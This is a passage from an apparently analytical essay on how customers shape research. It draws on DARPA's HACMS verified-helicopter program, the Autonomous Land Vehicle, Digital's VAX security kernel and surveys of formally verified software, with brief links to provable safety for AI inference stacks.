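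The firm has to find the people who will sign. AFWERX, the Air Force office that runs the open competitions, supplies a letter of introduction, the *Customer Memorandum Support Agreement* (2024), to help firms get signatures from both a program office, as the prospective customer, and an end user. AFWERX's *Customer Memorandum* (2025) requires three signatures before a firm can apply for the larger second-phase award, but it does not bind anyone to buy.

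These documents postdate most of the competitions in the study, so firms in the sample may have faced looser requirements. Still, the study compares projects where a military organization writes the problem with projects where a firm proposes one and then has to find somebody in the military who wants it. It does not compare research that had customers with research that had none. The better results when firms proposed the problem fit the history of Have Blue, where the Air Force served as the skeptic.

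A provable-safety project could work the same way, choosing its own target but needing to convince an operator before it gets money for a larger demonstration. It isn't clear how much the signatures contribute. Howell and colleagues found no effect from winning a second-phase award, the stage that now requires the memorandum. The prospect of that larger award may still have motivated firms in the first phase.

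### Verified software that reached use

None of these studies looks at verification specifically. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, come closer, with a survey that they last updated in January 2026. They searched the literature and circulated a questionnaire, which produced 65 candidates by October 2021. The survey's main table covers 32 systems:

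| Field | Systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Operating systems and related software | 8 | seL4, Microsoft's Hyper-V, PikeOS |
| Compilers | 6 | CompCert, CakeML |
| Software libraries | 5 | Amazon's s2n encryption library |
| Aeronautics | 4 | Software for the C-130J and the Eurofighter Typhoon, and for British air traffic control |
| Network applications | 4 | Quark, a web browser |
| Transport | 2 | An airport shuttle at Roissy, near Paris, and a Dutch tunnel control system |
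| Other | 3 | Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station |

A system counts as "deployed" here if there is strong evidence that several users run it in production, or if it is simply available on the web, in which case it may have no regular users. Under a stricter standard, which requires an organization that depends on the result, the clearest cases are the seven systems in aeronautics, transport and nuclear power. Several others belong to companies that sell or operate them, including Amazon and Microsoft. Most of the compilers and network applications began with research teams that chose their own targets.

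The seven systems are also much larger. Their median size in the survey's table is 150,000 lines of code, compared with about 9,400 for the 21 other systems whose size it gives. This is consistent with customers bringing constraints that researchers would rather avoid. An air traffic control system has to be as large as the job requires, while researchers who choose their own target can keep it small enough to verify.

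But a large system doesn't necessarily have a deep proof. The teams proved different kinds of properties, from the absence of certain run-time errors to full functional correctness, and the line counts can include code that nobody verified. Quark has 976,000 lines in the table and took less than one person-year, because its designers proved properties of a small kernel that controls what the rest of the browser can do. Effort also varies widely, even between systems of similar size. The survey gives 250 person-years for Sizewell B's 150,000 lines and 6 for CompCert's 135,000.

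The survey can't show that having a customer made deployment more likely, because it includes only deployed systems and leaves out any projects that had customers but failed. It does show that a system can be deployed without having a customer at the start, at least under the generous definition. CompCert and seL4 both began in research groups and are general-purpose tools that other people can build on. The systems with the most obvious customers were mostly made for a single aircraft, railway or power station.

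Nearly everything in the table is ordinary code, and none of the proofs concerns the behavior of a large neural network. The entries most similar to a frontier AI system's inference stack are Hyper-V, which keeps different customers' programs apart on shared machines, and s2n, which encrypts network connections. In both cases the company that needed the property also owned the software. The same could be true of a cloud company and its inference stack, but the survey contains no comparable case for a model's behavior.

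### Why transition is a poor measure of a good problem

A program can raise its transition rate by choosing easier problems. GAO found in 2013 that most of the Pentagon's dedicated transition programs formally screen candidate projects for mature technology and user demand. Screening makes sense for a program meant to deliver equipment, but it accounts for much of the program's success rate. Something similar may have happened at DARPA. Richardson reported that nearly 90% of the products it transitioned in the 1990s had reached at least the stage of a prototype demonstrated in realistic conditions, but had no comparable figure for products that did not transition.

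Maturing a technology also costs money that could have gone to other research. DARPA spent nearly $200 million on high-temperature superconducting materials, but only 10 to 20% went to early development. The rest paid for testing the technology in particular applications so that it would enter military systems. The spending may have been worthwhile, but it made the technology fit those applications better without necessarily producing a more general method.

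Adoption also does not show that the research made a difference. In *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization*, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports 438 transitions worth $8.1 billion from AFWERX's awards in fiscal 2025. Some of those firms would have sold to the military without an award, but the total does not show how many. Howell and colleagues had to compare winners with losing applicants to answer that question, and even their estimate concerns a firm's later sales, not the method it developed.

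The count also depends on when it is made. Richardson rated six of DARPA's products since 1958 as "disruptive", including stealth and the internet, but none from the 1990s, possibly because such effects take a long time to appear. A funder judging a verification program after four years will mostly see whether the first customer is satisfied.

Finally, a transition count doesn't show whether the adopted technology was any good. Richardson lists the programming language Ada among DARPA's successful large developments but notes that many people considered it a very bad idea. Ada later proved useful for verification. SPARK, a version of Ada designed to make proofs practical, underlies three of the four aeronautics systems in Huang and colleagues' survey. A funder could have learned little about this later use from Ada's original adoption or from the complaints about it.

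Like the scores in the earlier illustration, a transition rate is visible, but its correlation with generalization is unknown. It would be more informative to count only uses beyond the first customer's system and to record how much of the specification and proof each new team could keep. A compiler that many projects can use would score well on this measure, while a proof for a single power station would score poorly even if the station ran safely on the verified software for decades.

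## A case with a customer: DARPA's verified helicopter and what followed

DARPA launched the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) in 2012 to find out whether formal methods could make vehicles much harder to hack. One test vehicle was a helicopter that belonged to Boeing. The people who ran the program and worked on it have described what they changed and why, and their accounts show which choices they had to make because of the helicopter. Enough time has also passed to ask who used the results.

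Boeing doesn't seem to have chosen the problem. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, say the program focused on vehicles because their control systems are complex, critical and important to both military and civilian life. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who all managed the program for DARPA, add in *The HACMS program* (2017) that two existing pieces of verified software, the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler, were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund it. This was technology push, so the case mostly shows how a customer can change a problem that someone else chose.

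### An open drone and a restricted helicopter

HACMS used vehicles in pairs, each with an open experimental platform and a transition platform that only researchers with ties to its owner could work on. The aircraft team's experimental platform was a commercial quadcopter that ran open-source software. Its transition platform was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA paired ground vehicles in a similar way.

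Researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and people who knew the helicopter then applied the tools to it. This second step tested whether people other than the inventors could use the tools. According to Cofer and colleagues, engineers from Boeing's research division and its defense business made all the changes to the helicopter, with some support from the researchers.

Boeing was a weaker customer than the Air Force had been for Have Blue. Its research division belonged to the DARPA-funded team, and neither Fisher and colleagues nor Cofer and colleagues mention a promise by Boeing or a military service to buy the result. The helicopter was also a proxy for the version that American special operations forces fly, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025).

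DARPA reports that Boeing's engineers were confident the helicopter was immune to cyberattack. DARPA's hired attackers, the Red Team, compromised it within an hour through configuration and memory errors involving other companies' components. They could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. They also took over the quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator, crashing the operator's computer, and then posing as the operator. A customer may know its system very well and still be wrong about its weaknesses, in which case an independent evaluator can do more than the customer to show that a problem is real.

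### Three phases and a flight

The work ran in three phases of 18 months each:

| Phase | Quadcopter | Helicopter | Attack results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New flight and communication software, about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code | Existing mission software moved, unchanged, into a virtual machine on seL4 | No remote break-in to the quadcopter in six weeks |
| 2 | A second computer and unverified camera software added, with seL4 separating the camera software from critical code | Part of the mission software rewritten, with new checks on who is giving commands | Attackers who started with full control of the camera software could not get out of its partition |
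| 3 | Verified operating system on the flight computer, and a "geofence" to keep the aircraft inside a set area | Part of the flight-control software rewritten, and a geofence added | Attacks through a USB device and through camera software failed to endanger the flight |

After the first phase, the team had proved three main properties of the quadcopter. Its software was memory-safe, meaning it could not read or write outside its assigned memory, which rules out many common attacks. The quadcopter dropped every message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. If a valid message reached the quadcopter, the motor controller would eventually act on it. This does not guarantee that messages arrive, because an attacker can still jam the radio.

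The team had not proved every line of the "high-assurance" software correct. Much of the new code was in Ivory, a programming language the company Galois created for the program. Ivory guarantees memory safety, but memory-safe code can still compute the wrong answer. The first version also lacked some features of the original, including about a fifth of its satellite navigation functions.

The second phase tested the quadcopter harder. The Red Team received full administrator rights over the Linux partition that ran its camera software, as if an earlier attack had already succeeded. In one test they attacked from inside that partition during flight and destroyed the camera application, but everything the aircraft needed to fly kept working. At the end of this phase, 18 months earlier than planned, the helicopter flew with the new software, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

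The best-known demonstration took place in February 2017. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes how the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, and flew a routine mission by itself while under attack from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight, and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

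The Red Team's final report found no memory corruption or failure of isolation in the formally verified components it assessed, and judged the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack". DARPA's later descriptions are less careful, and its 2025 account says that such a proof "implies someone cannot hack it". But the threat model excluded physical access and assumed that the hardware was correct, and there was no defense against an attacker who had stolen an authorized user's identity. Kathleen Fisher, who started the program, gave a better summary in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*, saying that a skilled adversary with enough resources could probably still break in, though it would be much harder.

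### How the helicopter changed the research

The customer's influence is clearest in the quadcopter's design. The quadcopter originally had one computer. In the second phase the team gave it two, a flight computer to keep it stable and a mission computer to communicate with the ground, because the helicopter had two. Klein and colleagues say they made the design more complex than a quadcopter needs so that it would represent the helicopter. The team also added the Linux camera software in this phase, to mimic how real aircraft mix new code with old.

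The best evidence that a customer changed the problem would be a change to the research target that has a known date and can be traced to the customer's system. This change has both, but it is only partial evidence, because the published accounts don't show Boeing objecting to the simpler quadcopter. DARPA's managers had set up the pairing in advance so that the helicopter would have this effect. A funder can evidently impose some of a customer's discipline by choosing the right system, even if the customer makes few demands.

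There is better evidence that the helicopter imposed constraints the researchers would not have chosen. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, a lesson they draw from verification projects. It is easier to write a program and its proof together, because the programmer can make choices that help the proof. But the helicopter's mission computer already ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux, and designers can rarely replace everything on a real system. The researchers needed a way to make an aircraft safe when some of its software was old, unverified and possibly hostile.

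Their solution relied on seL4, which controls what every other program on the computer can reach. Its proof of correctness runs to roughly 480,000 lines. For this purpose the most useful theorem is integrity, which says that no component can change data unless the access policy explicitly allows it, whatever the component does. Engineers can therefore leave a bad component in place and limit what it can damage. Klein and colleagues describe the process in four steps:

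1. Put the existing software, unchanged, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This step adds no security by itself.
2. Split the software among several virtual machines, with narrow channels between them, so that a break-in to one does not spread.
3. Rewrite the most critical parts as small components that run directly on seL4, and leave the rest where it is.
4. Work out how secure the whole system is, using what is known about the architecture and each component.

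Klein and colleagues consider the ability to retrofit existing systems arguably the most impressive result of HACMS. It is also the strongest evidence that working on the customer's system helped, because the constraint that made the project messier led to the method that other projects could most easily reuse. But the method also built on earlier work. Computer scientists had been working on kernels that separate programs since at least 1981, and isolating mutually distrusting components was already one of seL4's main design goals.

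Other constraints weakened the guarantee. The quadcopter's flight computer ran eChronos, a verified operating system, but the helicopter's had to run VxWorks, a commercial system without that kind of proof, because of the hardware Boeing used. The team accepted this because the flight computer could communicate with the outside world only through the mission computer, which ran seL4. That argument is reasonable, but it makes the guarantee depend more on the mission computer. A team working only with its own quadcopter would not have needed the argument.

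The helicopter also gave the team properties to prove, because it used STANAG 4586, a standard protocol that lets several ground stations share control of an aircraft. One station might have permission to point the camera but not to change the route. The aircraft must not obey a station that lacks the required level of authority, and must not grant a level that the mission's rules forbid. The team modeled the protocol and verified these properties, which they would have had no reason to do for a hobby quadcopter with one operator.

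Military use made one part of the specification easier. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorized user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, because it would be a mistake to restrict in advance what a legitimate user does with a military drone. The specification therefore had to distinguish authorized commands from unauthorized ones, but it did not have to define which authorized commands were unwise. That assumption suits an air force, but for a language model it would leave out misuse by paying customers, which is one of developers' main concerns.

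### Properties that the architecture can enforce

Klein and colleagues are explicit about the limits of the method. It works where the architecture of the system can enforce the desired security property, perhaps with the help of a few small trusted components. Their example is the quadcopter's mission computer, which had to satisfy four requirements:

- only authenticated commands from the ground station reach the flight computer;
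- the cryptographic keys do not leak;
- nothing else sends messages to the flight computer;
- untrusted software, such as the camera's, cannot influence the flight.

The argument for the first requirement is that every path from the radio or the camera software to the flight computer passes through one component, which checks credentials. If that component works correctly and seL4 enforces the boundaries, an unauthenticated command cannot reach the flight computer. This is true however large or badly written the camera software is, so nobody has to understand it.

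The approach becomes less useful if the architecture changes while the system runs, or if the property depends on many or very large trusted components. The proof was incomplete even on these aircraft. The team had proved theorems about the kernel and parts of the code that connects components, but the step from those theorems to the security of the whole vehicle remained informal. The proofs also did not cover timing channels, through which one program can learn about another by measuring how long operations take.

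In an inference stack built this way, the language model would occupy the camera software's position as a large, unverified component. On the helicopter, compromised camera software could at worst send false data to the mission manager. The mission manager, the program in charge of the route, had to check that data before using it. It could test a proposed route against a geofence, but no similarly simple test exists for a model's medical advice.

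### Other vehicles

In the final phase, HACMS researchers tested whether their methods would carry over to other systems by working with several military programs on what they called transition studies. The targets included small ground robots, self-driving kits for military transport vehicles, control screens for ship machinery, networked weapons, and satellites. Every study produced a report on which HACMS tools could help. Some also applied the tools to part of the system, often with the target's own experts taking part.

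This is better evidence of generalization than a second helicopter flight would have been, because the systems had different sizes, owners and purposes. But a report that a tool could help is much weaker evidence than a working system that has survived an attack, and Fisher and colleagues give no attack results for these systems. They also don't say whether any study found the tools a poor fit. DARPA later reported successful applications to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, again without details of the tests.

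The targets were also similar in that each was a machine, or part of one, run by conventional software, and its designers could say which commands it should accept and which parts had to be kept apart. Moving a method from a helicopter to a truck is a real change in hardware and ownership, but the properties to prove hardly change. None of the studies concerned a system whose main risk came from the behavior of a learned component.

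DARPA's most ambitious example of reuse is Amazon. Rob McHenry, the agency's deputy director, told the magazine that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, had taken and tested early technology from HACMS and now depended on it daily to secure data and identify users. If so, the methods reached a setting close to an AI inference stack. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to HACMS. Fisher and colleagues cite Amazon's use of model checking, which exhaustively searches a design for errors, as one reason the time was right for formal methods. Their source dates from 2014, before HACMS had finished. Amazon probably drew on several lines of research, and McHenry was arguing for a wider rollout when he cited Amazon.

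### From researchers to product engineers

DARPA kept funding the field after HACMS. *Towards Resilient Systems in an Increasingly Hostile World* (Fisher, 2025) includes a timeline of ten further programs. Several dealt with obstacles to adopting verified software, such as old code, slow certification, and programs that need a patch but whose source code is lost. Customers may have influenced the choice of problems more in these later programs than they did within HACMS. The new programs could also mean that DARPA found it easier to start another research program than to get the previous one's results into use.

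Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE) aimed to automate what HACMS had done largely by hand. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) describes tools that analyze a model of a system, suggest security requirements, and insert components to meet them. If an engineer learns, for example, that the navigation software accepts malformed messages, the tools can add a filter, generate its code, and prove that the code matches its specification.

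The researchers tried the tools on the cockpit electronics of the CH-47F, a large Army transport helicopter. The task was to let pilots and soldiers connect wireless tablets without opening a new route for attackers. Product engineers at Collins Aerospace with no previous experience of formal methods did most of the work, and they finished on time and within budget. Their complaints about the documentation and about what the specification language could express led the researchers to improve the tools. This is the kind of influence one hopes a customer will have, although here it affected the tools more than the choice of problem.

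The demonstration ran in a laboratory, not in a flying helicopter. Collins both led the research and made the cockpit system, so the company was in effect its own customer. The seL4 proofs did not cover the processor in the demonstration system. Cofer and colleagues expected that a proof for it would differ only slightly from existing ones, which is plausible, but until someone completed that proof, the system lacked the full guarantee that made seL4 attractive.

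The next program, Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS), took on this problem among others. It is meant to let ordinary software developers produce and maintain verified systems. *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* (Cofer, 2024) presents one of its projects. According to one slide, defense contractors have a strong need for formal methods, but they have limited resources and trouble recruiting the right people, and the tools are fragile and don't fit their way of working. INSPECTA includes work on making seL4's proofs easier to move to new processors.

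INSPECTA also kept the paired platforms. Its open platform is drone software that any researcher can use. The transition platform in the 2024 plan came from the Army's Launched Effects, small drones that crews can fire from a tube. By September 2025, the team had run Collins's RapidEdge drone software, unmodified, in a virtual machine on seL4. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports that the software completed a simulated surveillance mission with several drones, using real computing hardware for part of the system.

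This was progress on a new product, but it was the first of the four retrofit steps, which Klein and colleagues say adds no security on its own. Two of the RapidEdge applications did not fit on the single processor core available under seL4 and ran elsewhere in the simulation. Support for several cores was still under development, and the team expected the drone's hardware to change soon. More than eight years after the helicopter's flight, fitting seL4 to a customer's product still required a research team and substantial new engineering.

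### Paying for the transition

The Army's interest seems genuine but came late. In *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025) recount that the Secretary of the Army rode in a self-flying Black Hawk helicopter in July 2024 and then asked how to stop enemies from hacking such aircraft. DARPA's director told her about HACMS, seven years after the program's main demonstration. The Army also took part in a DARPA test that secured a light vehicle called the MRZR. Mills and colleagues describe such successes as "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". The admission is striking because all three had close ties to DARPA: one was the Army's adviser to its director, another was a DARPA fellow, and the third supported the director's office.

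DARPA responded with the Resilient Software Systems Capstone, a set of roughly 24-month projects on working military systems. *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* states that the goal is to fund the transition of DARPA's tools to the military services. The projects will measure how much security the tools add and how much time, money and expertise they require, and the results will go into a guide for others. DARPA and the services share the cost, which by Richardson's standard is better evidence of a serious customer than anything in the published accounts of HACMS itself.

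The Air Force was the first to choose a system, the MQ-9 Reaper drone, in June 2025. According to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025), it chose the Reaper because the technical and cultural barriers were lower. An easy case is sensible for a first attempt, but good results on it will be weaker evidence about programs with older code or less willing staff. Projects with the Army, the Navy and NASA were to follow, and the Army was considering a whole line of purchases instead of a single vehicle.

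The Reaper project's design is more informative than a flight under attack would be. Engineers will run the new tools on past versions of the drone's software to show that they find flaws better than conventional testing does. This gives a baseline, which many demonstrations lack. The project also reflects what the Air Force wants. Testing a typical software upgrade on an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months, and one aim of the Capstone is to speed up official approval. Fisher lists a similar lesson from Amazon, where it was hard to convince managers to invest in security but easier to interest them in performance. Customers may adopt verification mainly because it saves time, which would give them more reason to prove the properties that speed up approval than those that matter most to an attacker.

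DARPA announced a companion scheme, the Resilient Software Systems Accelerator, in the same month and invited proposals that September. GrantExec's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, a summary for applicants, lists terms of up to $3 million per project for 18 months, starting in December 2025. A red team attacks the system before and after the tools are applied. Each team must include a defense contractor and a separate organization that develops the tools, so no company can be its own customer, as Collins was in CASE.

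By May 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee had ordered the Pentagon to write a strategy for getting DARPA's formal methods into production. *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a presentation by the official responsible for advanced software, reports over 20 successful transitions to military purchasing programs but doesn't name them. It also mentions a 2025 assessment that found benefits for cost, quality and schedule on one product, but gives no figures. The Capstone projects were still collecting data and were due to run until 2028, so the main evidence on costs and benefits was not yet available.

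More than 20 transitions would be a respectable record for a line of research, but the Army authors' complaint could still hold, since a transition can be small and lead to nothing else. Customers used the broader family of tools after research funding ended, but the same is not clearly true of the original helicopter. DARPA's 2025 account lists later work on satellites and trucks, but no Little Bird in regular service with the HACMS software.

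Funding for transition came only with a new program, eight years after the flight. One explanation is that HACMS never had a buyer. It had a customer's aircraft, which was enough to shape the research, but no organization had budgeted for the result. GAO's finding that demand is usually evident when a successful program starts fits this explanation. Shull puts more weight on practical obstacles: too few trained people, a belief that the methods are prohibitively expensive, no policy that rewards their use, and specialized tools that are hard to fit into a contractor's process. The two explanations are compatible, because a buyer who badly wanted the product would have had reason to remove some of these obstacles.

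Neither explanation implies that the researchers chose a bad problem. The Red Team had shown that the vehicles were vulnerable, and the solution worked within its stated limits. Software security is also easy to neglect, because a service that pays for it sees the cost immediately but may never learn which attacks it prevented. So slow adoption is weak evidence that the problem was a bad choice, though it is fairly strong evidence that a realistic demonstration won't create demand by itself.

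Wider adoption may also mean weaker guarantees. Shull proposes five levels of formal methods, from an automatically extracted description of a system's architecture to proofs of correctness and of security against defined threats. Shull expects many programs to benefit from the lighter methods. If most programs use only those, the Pentagon could report broad use of formal methods while few of its systems have protection like the helicopter's.

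One obstacle, the shortage of experts, is shrinking quickly. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2017 that many of the techniques were still confined to researchers with doctorates, and cited a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts worldwide. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The HACMS managers had advised against verifying existing programs like these. A team starting on the helicopter today might try to verify more of the old code instead of isolating it. The team would still need someone at Boeing or in the Army to decide which properties were worth proving, and in 2026 Shull was still asking contractors how the government should write such requirements into a contract.

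## Cases where the customer distorted the research or disappeared

The helicopter in HACMS gave researchers useful constraints even though nobody had promised to buy the result. About thirty years earlier, DARPA had built another program around military vehicles and other applications, and one of those applications was much less useful to the research.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative ran from 1983 to 1993, cost about $1 billion and aimed at machine intelligence. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) trace its structure to a disagreement between Robert Kahn, who conceived it, and Robert Cooper, DARPA's director. Kahn wanted to fund a broad base of research and see which applications became possible. Cooper believed that Congress and the military would pay only for products, so the published plan promised a self-driving vehicle for the Army,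 an electronic copilot for the Air Force and planning aids for the Navy. He expected the demands of these applications to drive the research.

The Army had not asked for the vehicle. Kahn first proposed an underwater one, but the Navy already had secret programs in that field, so DARPA chose a land vehicle. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager in charge, asked vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable and added about 20% to their targets. They objected, and Kelly compromised on a schedule that they still thought too hard. According to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), the plan set targets of 10 km/h on roads in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990, with off-road driving at up to 5 km/h from 1987.

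The contracts were signed in the wrong order. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the contract to build the vehicle in August 1984, but the university and industry groups that were to supply better vision software signed from January 1985 until well into 1986. DARPA added a demonstration in May 1985, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress, so Martin bought most of its components off the shelf. Bidders did not always put technical substance first. Shapiro, in *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, recalls helping with a 300-page proposal that covered the problem, the company's abilities and the management plan but had no technical approach.

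The vehicle passed its tests:

| Date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow about 1 km of fairly straight paved road, driving blind for up to a quarter of the time | 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds (about 3.5 km/h), with 870 meters under visual control |
| November 1985 | Drive at up to 10 km/h, take a sharp curve, stop at a junction, turn around and return, with no blind driving | Passed, though the vehicle often behaved erratically |
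| 1986 | Longer road run | 10 km/h over 4 km |
| From August 1987 | Cross open country, steering by its own sensors | 3.5 to 5 km/h, with about 75% of runs completed |
| November 1987 | Drive faster on roads and avoid obstacles | Top speed 20 km/h, average 14 km/h, and up to 8 km/h around plastic trash cans |

These were large advances. DARPA said the first run was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle, and the National Research Council later estimated the gain at about a thousandfold. But the software was narrow. It detected the edges of the road in a camera image, calculated the center line and steered along it. The first version worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. Its replacement assumed the ground was flat. A third version handled hills but failed on curves, and a fourth handled both but ran too slowly on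 the vehicle's computers. Shadows, dirt tracked onto the road and low autumn sun could all cause errors.

With a demonstration due every few months, Martin had little reason to look for a more general solution. One observer worried that the company was cutting corners by using the flat-ground version. A subcontractor's obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, so the subcontractor couldn't test it in a parking lot. In the two months before one demonstration, Martin ran more than 400 tests, which left outside researchers almost no time to try their own software on the vehicle, although this was one of its original purposes.

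In November 1987, the day after the most successful demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited the site. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, praised Martin's work but called the program "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and, in April 1988, canceled the program. The first phase had cost more than $13 million. Roland and Shiman conclude that the vehicle stifled the technology it was meant to advance, and that the money might have done more good in basic research.

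Carnegie Mellon provides the best support for this verdict. Its researchers needed a vehicle for experiments, so they converted a van, which they ran at 10 centimeters per second in early tests. The university also developed ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer from a person's driving. By 1991 it was driving at over 80 km/h, the speed DARPA had promised for 1990. According to Roland and Shiman, Strategic Computing had discounted the technique that achieved this.

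The comparison is somewhat unfair to Martin. A practical way to train networks like ALVINN had only recently appeared, so a more relaxed schedule might not have produced it much sooner. The National Research Council also credits the Martin vehicle with lessons that would have been hard to learn indoors. A dense bush looks like an obstacle to a laser scanner, though a heavy vehicle can push through it, and a steep slope can be dangerous even though it isn't an object. Researchers therefore had to replace the idea of an obstacle with the broader idea of ground that a particular vehicle can or cannot cross at a particular speed. The demanding environment gave them a better problem, but the deadlines discouraged them from working on it.

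The team also chose cross-country routes without any obstacles too small for the vehicle to detect, and it could reliably detect only obstacles at least two or three feet high. The results, including the speeds, therefore do not show how the vehicle would have done on unfamiliar ground.

The intended customer, the Army, had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which made it too easy a target. DARPA pushed for demonstrations because it wanted to impress Congress and the press. The vehicle better illustrates what a funder may do when the customer exists only in the plan, though it is usually cited as an example of a military application distorting research.

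The Navy's part of Strategic Computing suggests that a more interested customer would have helped. The Navy set the requirements, and DARPA installed a test system near the operations center at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, where it received the same data as the staff. Experienced officers used each version and told the developers what to change. Roland and Shiman consider the Navy's system the most successful of the original applications.

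But the Navy also had an easier problem, because planning and scheduling software made good progress in the 1980s while machine vision did not. The Air Force strongly supported the electronic copilot with money and staff, but DARPA still canceled it before it met its goals. An engaged customer may help mainly when the technology is nearly ready, and the same possibility complicates GAO's findings on committed users.

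In the 1990s the Army, now interested, backed and helped to fund a successor, Demo II, which was built around plausible military missions. The National Research Council found that its organizers, too, chose obstacles the vehicles could detect and tuned performance to the scenario. The Army then became overeager with the Future Combat System, a plan for robotic ground warfare that it began with DARPA at the end of the decade. *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham, 2019) describes the program as overly ambitious and says that the Army rushed it into acquisition. The Secretary of Defense eventually canceled it after the government had spent about $20 billion, so an eager customer can cause greater financial losses than an indifferent one.

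### Digital's VAX security kernel

Demand for secure computers looked much firmer than demand for robots. By 1970 the Air Force's airlift command wanted to handle occasional classified missions on a computer that people without security clearances also used. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the government tried to get such systems built. In 1972 an expert panel recommended basing them on a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every access to information, protects itself from tampering, and is small enough for people to analyze completely. The panel estimated that not having secure systems cost $100 million a year.

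The Pentagon first paid research contractors to build these systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish criteria and evaluate commercial products against them. The criteria, published in 1983 and known as the Orange Book, defined a series of ratings. Class C2 required fairly ordinary access controls. From B1 upward, a system also had to label its data and users, and stop any program from copying secret information where someone with a lower clearance could read it. The highest rating, A1, required formal verification of the system's design. The government center that ran the evaluations expected vendors to start at C2 and move quickly to higher ratings, and expected customers to buy what they built.

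Digital Equipment Corporation, then a leading computer maker, aimed for A1. Its VAX security kernel was a virtual machine monitor, a program that runs several virtual machines on one computer. *A Retrospective on the VAX VMM Security Kernel* (Karger, Zurko and colleagues, 1991) describes how the team adapted hardware, built-in processor instructions and software to meet the A1 requirements while still running Digital's standard operating systems. The kernel worked well enough that the team did much of its development inside virtual machines running on it. It was an unusually realistic target for verification research, in large part because of the prospect of government sales.

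Digital canceled it in 1990, before it went on sale. Lipner, one of its developers, says the market was too small. The evaluation record supports this. The center completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including some of successive versions of the same product. Of these, 60 were at C2 or B1 and only four were at A1. IBM built a version of an operating system for class B2, two steps below A1, and gave it to a consulting company rather than keep selling it.

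The government itself had lowered its demands. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies handling national security information to use class C2 systems. Most vendors had their standard products evaluated at that level, so agencies could comply without paying extra for anything stronger. Private companies turned out not to want security labels. *NetTop 8 Years Later*, a retrospective on a later National Security Agency project, considers the government market far too small to have influenced successful commercial vendors.

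The security policy the government had asked for was also a problem. The Naval Research Laboratory tried the standard model of labeled security on military email and found it almost unusable. People could work only if some programs had permission to break the rules, and every exception weakened the argument that the system was secure. An A1 proof could therefore be correct and still concern a policy that users could not work under. More careful proof would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the specification.

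Part of the trouble was that vendors dealt mainly with the center, which wrote the criteria and judged the products, while other agencies had to buy them. Users might have asked much sooner whether they could send email. Vendors and evaluators instead argued for years about the meaning of terms such as "named object", and vendors hired people to write design documents that satisfied evaluators but did not guide the vendors' own programmers.

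The customer failed most obviously by not staying, but it also wanted the wrong things. A different customer could have helped with both problems. In the 1970s the Air Force's data center in the Pentagon had a specific need for programmers with Secret clearances to write models that analysts would run on Top Secret data. It bought a modified commercial system for this, and informal reports suggest that the labels were useful there. Digital would have learned more from firm orders from a few such agencies than from the existence of a rating. But those orders might not have covered the cost of a general product, in which case Digital would have been right not to start developing one.

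The cancellation is weak evidence that Digital chose the wrong technical problem. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) revisits the project for its lessons on access control, layered design, keeping a system small and verifying it. Digital's engineers also used what they had learned when they designed the company's next processor, Alpha, to support virtual machines from the start. HACMS later relied on a similar arrangement, and cloud companies now need the same kind of isolation. The cloud market arrived too late for Digital and did not depend on military labels.

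At the lower ratings, by contrast, "C2 by '92" succeeded as a transition policy, since vendors complied and agencies bought the products. But by the late 1990s independent researchers were finding security flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products held up no better under attack than unevaluated ones. Some C2 features, such as letting users control who can open their files, are common today, but Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

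### The dispute over university research

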